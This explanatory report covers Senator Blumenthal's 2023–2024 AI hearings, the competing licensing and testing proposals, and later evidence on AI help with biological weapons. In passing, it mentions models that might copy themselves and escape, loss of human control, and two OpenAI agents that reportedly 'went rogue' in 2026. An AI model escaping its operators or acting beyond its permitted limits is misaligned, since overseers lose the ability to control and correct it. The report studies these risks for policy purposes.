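# Richard Blumenthal's Senate Hearings on AI and His Licensing Framework for Advanced Models

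## Who Blumenthal is and what a Senate subcommittee can do

Richard Blumenthal is a Democratic senator from Connecticut. He chaired six Senate hearings on artificial intelligence in 2023 and 2024. In September 2023, he and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, published a one-page plan for federal AI law, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act ("the framework"). They proposed requiring companies that do high-risk AI development to get a license from an independent public body. Congress has not enacted this requirement. In September 2025, the two senators introduced a bill for compulsory federal testing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act ("the evaluation bill"), and a year later they were still asking for a vote on it.

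Blumenthal came to AI as a litigator, having been Connecticut's attorney general from 1991 until he entered the Senate in January 2011. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can sue companies on the public's behalf. Blumenthal sued tobacco companies and Microsoft, among many others. Hawley once held the same office in Missouri, and at the hearing of September 12, 2023, Blumenthal said that they both had "a deep and abiding affection" for the enforcement powers of state attorneys general (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025).

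The hearings took place in the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, part of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The subcommittee had eleven members in 2023, six Democrats and five Republicans. Blumenthal chaired it because Democrats then held the Senate. Hawley was its ranking member, meaning the senior member from the minority party.

### What a hearing can do

A hearing is a session in which senators question witnesses in public. The Judiciary Committee customarily puts witnesses under oath, so a deliberate lie about anything important is a crime. Witnesses submit written statements, speak for a few minutes and then answer questions. Senators can send them more questions in writing afterwards, as four senators did with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, after he testified in May 2023.

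All of this goes into a public record, along with any material that outside groups persuade a senator to submit. The record of that first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), runs past page 1,480, and one report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, fills more than 1,200 of those pages. Printing is slow, and the volume for the September 2023 hearing is dated 2025.

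Committees can also subpoena people and documents, but a Senate chair can seldom do this alone. The law firm Jenner & Block explains in *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a client note dated November 4, 2026, that a Judiciary Committee subpoena generally requires either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. For the AI hearings, Blumenthal spoke of inviting industry leaders and said that some had already committed to come.

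Much of the rest of a chair's power comes from publicity. Blumenthal said at the first hearing that the AI industry did not have to wait for Congress, and that he hoped it would act voluntarily, as many social media companies had failed to do. A hearing may have prompted at least one such action. On September 12, 2023, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that his company had that day endorsed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. Nothing in the testimony shows that the hearing caused the endorsement, and companies can drop voluntary commitments.

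A subcommittee cannot make law, fine a company, order it to stop training a model or grant it a license. Only the full committee can send a bill to the Senate floor. A subcommittee hearing also reaches few lawmakers. Nine of the eleven members came to the first hearing, with four more senators from the full committee, and seven came in September 2023. Blumenthal seems to have been well aware of this problem. He said in September that he would hold more hearings because the way to build a coalition was to spread the information as widely as possible among colleagues.

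He presided over all six hearings on AI.

| Date | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Rules for artificial intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI); Christina Montgomery (IBM); Gary Marcus (New York University, emeritus) |
| July 25, 2023 | Principles for regulation | Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley); Yoshua Bengio (Mila and Université de Montréal); Dario Amodei (Anthropic) |
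| September 12, 2023 | Legislating on artificial intelligence | William Dally (Nvidia); Brad Smith (Microsoft); Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| January 10, 2024 | The future of journalism | Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York); Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance); Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters); Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| April 16, 2024 | Election deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire secretary of state); Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI); Ben Colman (Reality Defender); Rijul Gupta (DeepMedia) |
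| September 17, 2024 | Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown University); Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google); William Saunders (formerly OpenAI); David Evan Harris (University of California, Berkeley) |

The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the hearings one series title, so its notices are easy to mix up. *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) is the notice for the July 2023 hearing. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the notice for the January 2024 hearing, which dealt with AI and the news business, and Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024) has the full witness list. The April 2024 hearing dealt with deepfakes (fake audio, images or video that pass for real) in election campaigns. *Oversight of AI* (2024), without the periods, is the notice for the September 2024 hearing.

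### From a hearing to a statute

In September 2023, Blumenthal described the framework as "basically a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation" and the hearings as a means to that end.

A framework in this sense is a statement of principles. It has no legal force, no bill number and no place on the Senate's calendar, and nobody votes on it. Its authors can change it whenever they like. Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the page to invite comment. Its vagueness is useful because a senator or a company can support a principle without agreeing on who would run the agency or how large the fines would be, but this also makes support for the framework weak evidence of support for any particular law.

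A bill is a proposed law, in full legal wording, that a member of Congress formally introduces. The Senate sends it to a committee, which may amend it, approve it or, most often, take no action. Committee approval does not make a bill law. At the first AI hearing, Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, spoke proudly of four bills on the abuse of children online that the committee had just passed unanimously. Each still needed the approval of the full Senate, the House of Representatives and the president.

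A bill becomes a statute when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber overrides a veto. Companies don't have to obey it until then. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that hasn't become law by the end expires, so its sponsors have to introduce it again. The evaluation bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

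For most bills, the hardest step in the Senate is ending debate. Under Senate rules, debate can continue until three-fifths of the whole Senate, or 60 senators when no seat is vacant, vote to end it. Passing the bill then takes only a simple majority, but 41 senators can block that vote by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. A bill with 55 supporters therefore usually fails. Nominations are exempt from the 60-vote requirement, as are some budget bills under a procedure called reconciliation. But reconciliation excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and that would very probably rule out a license for AI developers.

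This is why a Republican partner mattered so much to Blumenthal, and it may help explain why he misjudged the timing. He said in September 2023 that he hoped to have legislation by the end of that year. Durbin had been less hopeful in May, when he told the first hearing that Congress was not designed to deal with rapid technological change and that the Senate in particular existed to "slow things down".

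### The kinds of rule at issue

In this report, "advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also called frontier models. In May 2023 these included GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model. Blumenthal predicted at the first hearing that in a decade people would look back on GPT-4 as they do on the first clunky cell phones. Because the most capable models keep changing, a law on advanced AI needs a definition that won't become outdated.

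Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death or of lasting loss of human control. It excludes harm to particular people or groups, however serious. When Blumenthal opened the first hearing, he listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes, and said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. None of these is a catastrophic risk by this definition. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Someone cheated with a cloned voice can sue afterwards, and the prospect of paying damages may make companies more careful. After a catastrophe there may be nobody able to sue or pay, so people who worry mainly about catastrophes tend to want a check before the harm occurs.

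Such checks differ in how much power they give to the authority.

Registration is the mildest. It is a duty to give a public authority information, and the authority has no power to refuse. In the United States a new car model comes to market under something close to this, as far as safety is concerned. The maker files identifying details with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, certifies for itself that the model meets federal safety standards, and starts selling. The agency can order a recall later, but it does not pass judgment first. (Exhaust emissions are another matter: the Environmental Protection Agency has to certify those before the car goes on sale.)

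Licensing forbids an activity to anyone who lacks permission. The authority grants permission on conditions and can refuse or revoke it. For example, the state tests drivers before it licenses them and can suspend a license after a conviction for drunk driving. But the license belongs to the driver, so someone who buys a different car does not have to retake the test.

Under pre-deployment approval, an authority must judge each product safe before its release, however good the maker's record. A drug company that has sold medicines for a century must still submit trial results for its next drug to the Food and Drug Administration and wait for a decision.

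The differences would be large for an AI company. Under a registration rule, OpenAI would have to tell an agency that it was training a new model, and could then carry on. A licensing law would require OpenAI to get permission to do that sort of work at all, and to keep meeting the license's conditions. With pre-deployment approval, it would have to wait for a decision on each new model before releasing it. In practice, these categories can overlap. If an agency makes good test results for each new model a condition of keeping the license, licensing works much like pre-deployment approval, so two people who both say they favor "licensing" may have quite different laws in mind.

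Blumenthal described the framework in September 2023 as a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. That is closer to licensing a driver than to approving a medicine. Some colleagues thought existing law was enough. He answered that the country already had rules for airline and drug safety, and that nobody took this as a reason to do without specific protections for medical devices or cars. The comparison supports having rules specific to AI, but it does not settle which kind, because cars and medical devices are regulated differently.

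### Where things stand in December 2026

No federal law requires a license to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal and Hawley have turned to the evaluation bill, and in September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on it, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026) gives the new Senate majority as 56 to 44. A November 19 letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, was slightly more cautious, putting it at "as many as 56 seats". Even 56 seats would leave the party four votes short of 60. If every Democrat backed the evaluation bill, Hawley's vote would bring the total to 57, and the sponsors would still need three more Republicans and the president's signature.

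Senate Democrats spent November debating how to set limits on AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Hickenlooper complained in a letter that the Senate was acting too slowly and suggested a select committee on AI, a special panel with its own staff and powers. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, wanted a joint committee of both parties. Van Hollen's program also included mandatory independent evaluation and legal liability for AI developers, Giella reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). Both ideas have much in common with what Blumenthal and Hawley have sought. Hickenlooper did not include licensing among the policies he listed.

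Blumenthal will probably lead two panels from January 2027. The Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Blumenthal Statement on House Republicans' Secretive Effort to Cut Veterans Benefits* (2026) lists him as that committee's incoming chairman. PBS News' *Sen. Blumenthal says federal prosecutor attempting to investigate him* (2026) reports that he is also due to take over the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations again, having chaired it in 2023 and 2024. In the same story, Blumenthal said a US attorney in Texas had sent him a letter telling him that he was under investigation for conducting a congressional inquiry. He called the matter baseless and wrote in his reply that the public had a right to know how corporations came to donate millions of dollars to projects that President Trump supports.

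Durbin is retiring, and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island plans to succeed him at the head of the Judiciary Committee. The investigations post may give Blumenthal more leverage on AI than he had in 2023 as chair of the privacy subcommittee. Jenner & Block notes that under the current rules, the investigations chair can issue a subpoena alone and only has to notify the ranking member. Blumenthal could therefore demand an AI company's internal safety records without any Republican votes, unless the rules change when the new Congress meets. But the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations does not write legislation, so a licensing or testing law would have to go through another committee.

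## The May 2023 hearing and Sam Altman's proposal for a license

Sam Altman, whose company had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier, suggested licensing AI developers when he testified at Blumenthal's first hearing, on May 16, 2023. Blumenthal had opened the hearing by asking for safety testing, disclosure of known risks, access for independent researchers, bans on some uses and legal liability for harm, but he had not mentioned a license or a new agency. By the end of the morning, senators from both parties were debating whether to create an agency to issue licenses.

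### A speech in a cloned voice

The hearing began with a recording of a cloned version of Blumenthal's voice, warning about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and deepening inequality. Afterward, he told the room that the voice and the words were not his. The audio came from voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the text when asked how he would open the hearing.

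Blumenthal had also asked ChatGPT why it picked those themes, and he read its answer into the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. The answer cited "a strong record in advocating for consumer protection and civil rights" and his interest in data privacy and discrimination by algorithms. He thanked Altman for the endorsement. A chatbot's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of how it produced that output, and Blumenthal was careful to call it "apparent reasoning". Still, the speech was close to what he then said himself. Neither the speech nor the explanation mentioned catastrophic risk.

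Blumenthal played the recording to make a serious point. He said it would have been "really frightening" if the voice had endorsed Vladimir Putin's leadership or called on Ukraine to surrender.

### Three plans

The three witnesses agreed that Congress should regulate AI, but they wanted quite different laws. Their agreement surprised Dick Durbin, who could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

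| | Altman (OpenAI) | Marcus (New York University) | Montgomery (IBM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the rules into play | A model above a set level of capability | Release to a very large public | A high-risk use, such as in elections |
| Who checks | A new licensing agency and independent auditors | A new agency and outside scientists | Existing regulators, with companies assessing themselves |
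| Before training | The developer needs a license | No check | No check |
| Before release | The model must pass safety tests | The developer must show that benefits outweigh harms | Companies assess the impact of high-risk uses |
| After release | The agency can withdraw the license | The agency can recall the product | Companies disclose their use of AI and answer for harm |

Altman gave his fullest answer to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness what they would do as "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would form an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Lindsey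 Graham, a South Carolina Republican, liked the idea of licensing. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and Altman agreed that the AI agency should be able to put a company out of business.

Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the licensing scheme was meant for AI approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do), not for what models could do in 2023. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, then asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest way was to set a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. He said Congress would have to keep adjusting the threshold, perhaps lowering it as algorithms became more efficient.

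Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Ossoff pressed him for examples, and he named models that can influence a person's behavior or beliefs and models that could help create novel biological agents. The first example doesn't fit well with what he had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, Gary Marcus had cited a new, unreviewed paper reporting that existing language models could change their users' views, so a strict threshold for persuasion might have covered products already on sale.

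Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wanted a safety review before widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The developer would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders would judge it. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. He thought it should have Cabinet rank because the risks were numerous and the subject was technical. He also asked for public funding for research into trustworthy AI. One product that worried him was Auto-GPT, free software that other programmers had built a few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT. It gave a language model access to the internet and to source code, and Marcus wanted an outside body to check such products for security problems before release.

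Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for what IBM calls precision regulation, which means rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. Congress would define the high-risk uses. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, companies would also test for bias and other effects on the public and attest that they had done so.

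Graham asked her whether there should be a new agency. "I don't think so," she said, and later added that existing regulators could deal with present harms without waiting for one. But she also told Graham that some AI tools might need a license, and when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked if she could imagine a need for a nimble monitoring agency, she said, "Oh, absolutely."

### The same new model under each plan

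Suppose a company plans to train a model far more capable than GPT-4. It hopes to use the model in a chatbot with 100 million users and sell it to banks to decide who gets a loan. Suppose too that the finished model will be able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus, though no one knows this at the start.

Under Altman's plan, the company would need a license, probably before training began. The finished model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, and outside experts would check the results. If the tests were good enough to detect the problem, the company could not release the model until it had fixed it. But nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a license to train would have to depend on a forecast of those capabilities or on the planned amount of computing, which the company knows in advance. This is a practical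 argument for the compute threshold, the option Altman liked less.

Marcus would let the company train the model freely. He told the senators that companies could release products to a million or even 10 million people and learn from what went wrong, but shouldn't reach 100 million without outside review. Reviewers would then find the biological danger if they looked for it. A small release would reveal common faults like bad medical advice while limiting the damage, but it would protect poorly against the virus, because one malicious user among the first million would be enough. But Marcus did not treat the 100 million threshold as a strict rule, and his remarks on Auto-GPT suggest that he would have wanted an earlier review for a product with obvious dangers.

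Montgomery's rules would apply to uses of a model rather than to the model itself. A bank that used one to judge loan applications would have to assess it for bias and tell applicants that they were dealing with AI. For someone wrongly refused a loan, this is the most useful of the three plans. It would do little to stop someone from using a model to make a virus. Congress could list the making of pathogens as a high-risk use, but a person planning an attack would ignore the requirement to file an impact assessment. Hirono made a milder version of this objection at the hearing. She said that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud, and she did not see how rules based on use would distinguish between the two.

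### Jobs and the end of humanity

In his opening statement, Blumenthal had called job loss perhaps his biggest nightmare, and he returned to it in his first round of questions. He quoted Altman as calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs" and asked him to name his own biggest nightmare.

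It is hard to read the quotation as a warning about unemployment, because mass unemployment would be terrible but would not threaten humanity's existence. Altman didn't correct Blumenthal, and talked only about jobs. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said that it was good at tasks, which are only parts of jobs. He thought it would eliminate some jobs entirely and that better ones would replace them.

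Montgomery spoke next, about retraining workers. Marcus then told Blumenthal that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Blumenthal let Altman answer again. Altman said his worst fear was that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Even then, he did not mention human extinction or AI systems escaping human control.

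These subjects did come up later, when Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, on purpose or by accident, "to kill all of us". Altman proposed testing whether models can copy themselves and escape. This was as close as the hearing came to discussing how to prevent loss of control, and few people followed it up.

Near the end, Altman said it was appropriate that the hearing had mostly dealt with current risks, but he also wanted time for the problems that more capable systems would bring. Blumenthal said they had talked about this in private, and that such dangers "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". So he had heard the argument about catastrophic risk by May 2023 and took it seriously. In public, he still ranked it below the loss of jobs, and when he suggested what Altman might have meant, he readily turned a warning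 about extinction into one about the economy.

Hawley asked the witnesses about an open letter, signed by Marcus, that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. But he objected to a pause of fixed length and argued that models should instead meet safety standards before training. Blumenthal also opposed a halt, saying he would be "very, very worried" about "a flat stop sign" because foreign adversaries would carry on. Licensing fits this position because it lets developers who meet the conditions keep working.

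### Blumenthal's doubts about a new agency

By the second round of questions, Altman, Marcus, Graham and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had all supported creating an agency. Blumenthal was more cautious. He reminded the witnesses that he had spent most of his career in enforcement, as a federal prosecutor and then as state attorney general. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but if they lacked enough money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". He meant especially the AI companies' scientists.

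Blumenthal said that for every success in government regulation, you could think of five failures. His examples included the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Marcus had just recommended the FDA as a model for AI, and Altman had cited the IAEA as a precedent for international rules.

The point about expertise counts against all three plans. Montgomery wanted to rely on existing regulators, but she agreed with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that they lacked resources and legal powers. Altman's agency would need people able to find dangerous capabilities in models that their own makers did not fully understand. When Kennedy asked Altman if he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said, "I love my current job," and offered to send a list of people who could do it. An agency that has to ask the leading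 company for names starts at a disadvantage.

Hawley doubted that any agency would stay independent of the industry, and he suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. But Blumenthal said that the slow pace of Congress might be a reason to have an agency, provided that its rules were enforceable.

Blumenthal's closing remarks were warmer. He said that many industries tell senators they favor rules, "but not those rules", and then object to every rule anyone proposes. He sensed that these witnesses' willingness was "genuine and authentic".

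### What Altman has said since

In 2023 Altman wanted a public agency that could refuse or withdraw licenses, but in May 2025 he opposed requiring government approval before models are released. During 2026 he and OpenAI moved back toward compulsory federal rules, though they have not renewed their support for a government veto.

Even in 2023, Altman asked for less in his written statement than in his spoken testimony. The statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. At the hearing, he dropped registration, the milder alternative. He told Graham that OpenAI had been calling for licenses, and he listed a licensing agency first in his answer to Kennedy.

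Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. According to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, Altman said requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the US lead. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the rejected idea more broadly, as a requirement that developers vet their systems before release. GigaLaw's version seems closer to what Altman objected to, since OpenAI already tested its own models. Either way, he was rejecting something he had recommended two years earlier.

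He agreed that day with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that rules should depend on risk, and he accepted that there would have to be "some guardrails". But when Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes.

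His stated reason was competition. He told the committee that American models were the best in the world but that their lead over China was "not a huge amount", and he asked for an approach like the one the government had taken to the early internet. He had raised this concern in 2023 too, when he warned Welch that an agency might slow American industry while China moved faster, but at the time he thought the risk was worth taking.

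Political convenience may also have played a part. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who noted that senators had talked about reining in AI under President Biden and about building it out under President Trump. Wildeford's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The timing supports this, though it remains a guess.

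In June 2026, OpenAI set out a more detailed position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would conduct the evaluations once it had enough staff and expertise. Developers would have to publish the findings, explain how they had responded, and pay for a yearly outside audit.

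But the evaluator's job would be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A critic quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* found it unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggested that a model was too dangerous to release. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would decide, and might face bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit if someone came to harm. The plan is therefore closer to registration than to licensing, though it demands much more of companies than simple registration would.

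OpenAI gave practical reasons for leaving out the veto. It wanted to avoid relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper", and it worried that slow evaluations would discourage companies from releasing models in small steps and learning from each. It also warned against giving a new institution more work than it could handle. Blumenthal had made a similar point about agencies in 2023, but he concluded that Congress should give them the money and scientists they needed.

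Altman lobbied for the same division that week. He was asking lawmakers to pay for more federal testing and to reject any requirement for approval before release, according to people familiar with his message who spoke to The Next Web for *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. The president had just signed an order asking companies to submit new models for up to 30 days of voluntary testing.

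Altman's tone changed again in July, after two of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) went rogue. On a visit to the Capitol on July 29, he said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). But he would not commit to mandatory vetting, as PYMNTS noted in *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*. He said only that the government should be able to test models with new levels of capability.

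By September, OpenAI was asking Congress to act before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief lobbyist, Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities and said that a recent jump in capabilities had led the company to support some state bills it had not previously endorsed. Five days later, Altman wrote that he would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but that OpenAI would not wait for one. The company was now writing safety cases before any training run it expected to increase capabilities significantly, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). This resembles the check before training that Altman had recommended to Hawley, except that OpenAI now checks itself. The next day, he told a conference that he was "very confident" in the industry's ability to develop AI safely, according to Deccan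 Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026).

Altman had told Hirono that he was proposing licenses for future systems, so one could defend his consistency in 2025 by saying he may have thought the time had not come. This defense is weaker for 2026. In early September, OpenAI was about to release Astra, the first model it had placed at its own "critical" level for cyber capabilities. The government reviewed Astra beforehand, but only because OpenAI agreed. "But we of course did it," Altman said in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

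In the same interview, Altman said he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after his 2023 testimony. He said it had not done so because the technology was moving fast and it was hard to know how to "regulate the right things and not slow down innovation". He did not mention that he had urged Congress that June not to require approval.

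## Catastrophic risk in the July 2023 hearing

Blumenthal spoke openly about human extinction at his second AI hearing, on July 25, 2023. Ten weeks earlier, he had suggested that Altman's warning about the end of humanity might really be about jobs. This time he said that the word he kept hearing about AI was "scary", that people were gripped by the thought of a machine out of control, and that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced such fears.

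Dario Amodei had worked at OpenAI and now ran Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for helping to develop deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade studying how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. That May, all three had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, five senators came to hear them, compared with thirteen at the first hearing.

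The discussion conflated three dangers: people deliberately using AI to kill on a large scale, AI systems escaping their operators' control, and a few companies gaining too much power. The distinction matters because some remedies for the first two would make the concentration of power worse.

### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

Amodei (2023) began *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* with the speed of AI progress. He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 30 to 400 times in two years. He concluded that Congress should write rules for the AI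 systems that would exist in two or three years.

He then sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive. Bias, invasion of privacy and misinformation were already here. Misuse of AI for large-scale destruction might come within two to three years, and the dangers of highly autonomous systems would come later. He asked the senators to concentrate on misuse because it was severe and close. He thought the later dangers were real but too abstract to make policy about directly, and that dealing with nearer ones would be good practice for them.

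Amodei's main evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that nobody can get from a textbook or a search engine, which helps protect the public. The researchers examined whether AI could supply that expertise. Amodei reported that current systems could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that systems would be able to fill in all of them in two to three years, which would allow many more people to attempt a large-scale attack.

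In his written statement, Amodei said this risk would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left out that condition when he read his opening remarks aloud, though he asked for restraints later in the hearing.

Amodei's argument is weakest where it moves from general progress to skill in biology. Even if systems become 30 times more powerful, that alone doesn't show which missing steps they will master, and Amodei gave no method for predicting this. He also described the study only in very general terms and offered senators private briefings on the rest. There are good reasons not to publish such details, but the public had to rely on a chief executive's account of his own company's findings.

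Russell's written statement, in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), cited an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students got chatbots to give them worrying guidance about pandemic pathogens within an hour. His account mentions no comparison group that used only a search engine, so it's hard to say how much the chatbots added.

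Amodei made three recommendations. First, he wanted the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the finished models on companies' servers, and he said developers like Anthropic should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. Second, he wanted a law requiring new models to pass safety tests both during training and before release. He admitted that this pre-deployment approval might slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown "may be a necessary outcome". Third, he asked for public money for the science of testing. He told Blumenthal that the regulations would be "a rubber stamp" without good measurement, and nobody could yet find all of a model's dangerous abilities without releasing it widely.

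He presented these as a package. Keeping chips and models away from adversaries would give the country time to impose strict rules on its own companies, and better measurement would make those rules effective. His written statement suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee the testing, but he told Hawley he didn't mind whether a new or existing agency did it, as long as it happened fast.

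Blumenthal asked Amodei whether the law should set qualifications for the people who test AI models. Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts, while Blumenthal understood that another company had basically used graduate students. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but thought it mattered more that the tests could change as people learned. He compared AI in 2023 to aviation a few years after its invention, when people knew little about why planes crashed.

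All three witnesses worried about open models, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and alter. Amodei said a company running its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but loses all of these powers once it publishes the model. He thought the open models released so far carried relatively limited risks, but that future ones were on "a very dangerous path". Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about its release of the LLaMA model. Russell compared such releases to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label telling customers not to put too much of it in one place. He said the label would not free the seller from liability.

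### The forecast and what followed

Two to three years from the hearing meant July 2025 to July 2026. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says the company released Claude Opus 4, a large language model (LLM), with stricter protections against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give real help with such weapons to people with basic scientific training, but it had not established that the model was dangerous and called the protections precautionary.

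The company had run controlled trials in which people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and the people who had used Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors.

Someone with a written plan for a weapon still has to make it. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory experiment in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which suggests that hands-on skill may be a weaker barrier than many people assume. The experiment had too few participants, and its tasks were too simple, to settle either point.

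In 2023, the year Amodei testified, other researchers ran a planning trial and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with language models and plans made with the internet alone. Anthropic acknowledges this result but argues that models had become much better by mid-2025. A virology troubleshooting test designed by SecureBio, an outside organization, provides some support for that. Claude's score on the test rose within a year from below that of world-class experts to comfortably above it.

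Amodei returned to the subject on January 26, 2026, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that by mid-2025 models might already have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thought they were probably "approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process of making a weapon. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings.

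This was two and a half years after the hearing. "Approaching" falls short of filling in all the missing pieces, so by his own account the forecast had not quite come true, though it had six months left. It looks right about the direction and roughly right about the timing. The evidence is much stronger for written plans than for laboratory work, and the strongest evidence comes from the company whose chief executive made the forecast.

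He had predicted what people would be able to do if companies added no safeguards, and several companies added them, so the lack of a major AI-assisted biological attack shouldn't count against him. In the essay, he says he would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible. The best objection he knows of is that people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for months of work, or may not want to risk infecting themselves. He replies that motives change, that organized terrorists can be very patient, and that such an attack "only has to materialize once".

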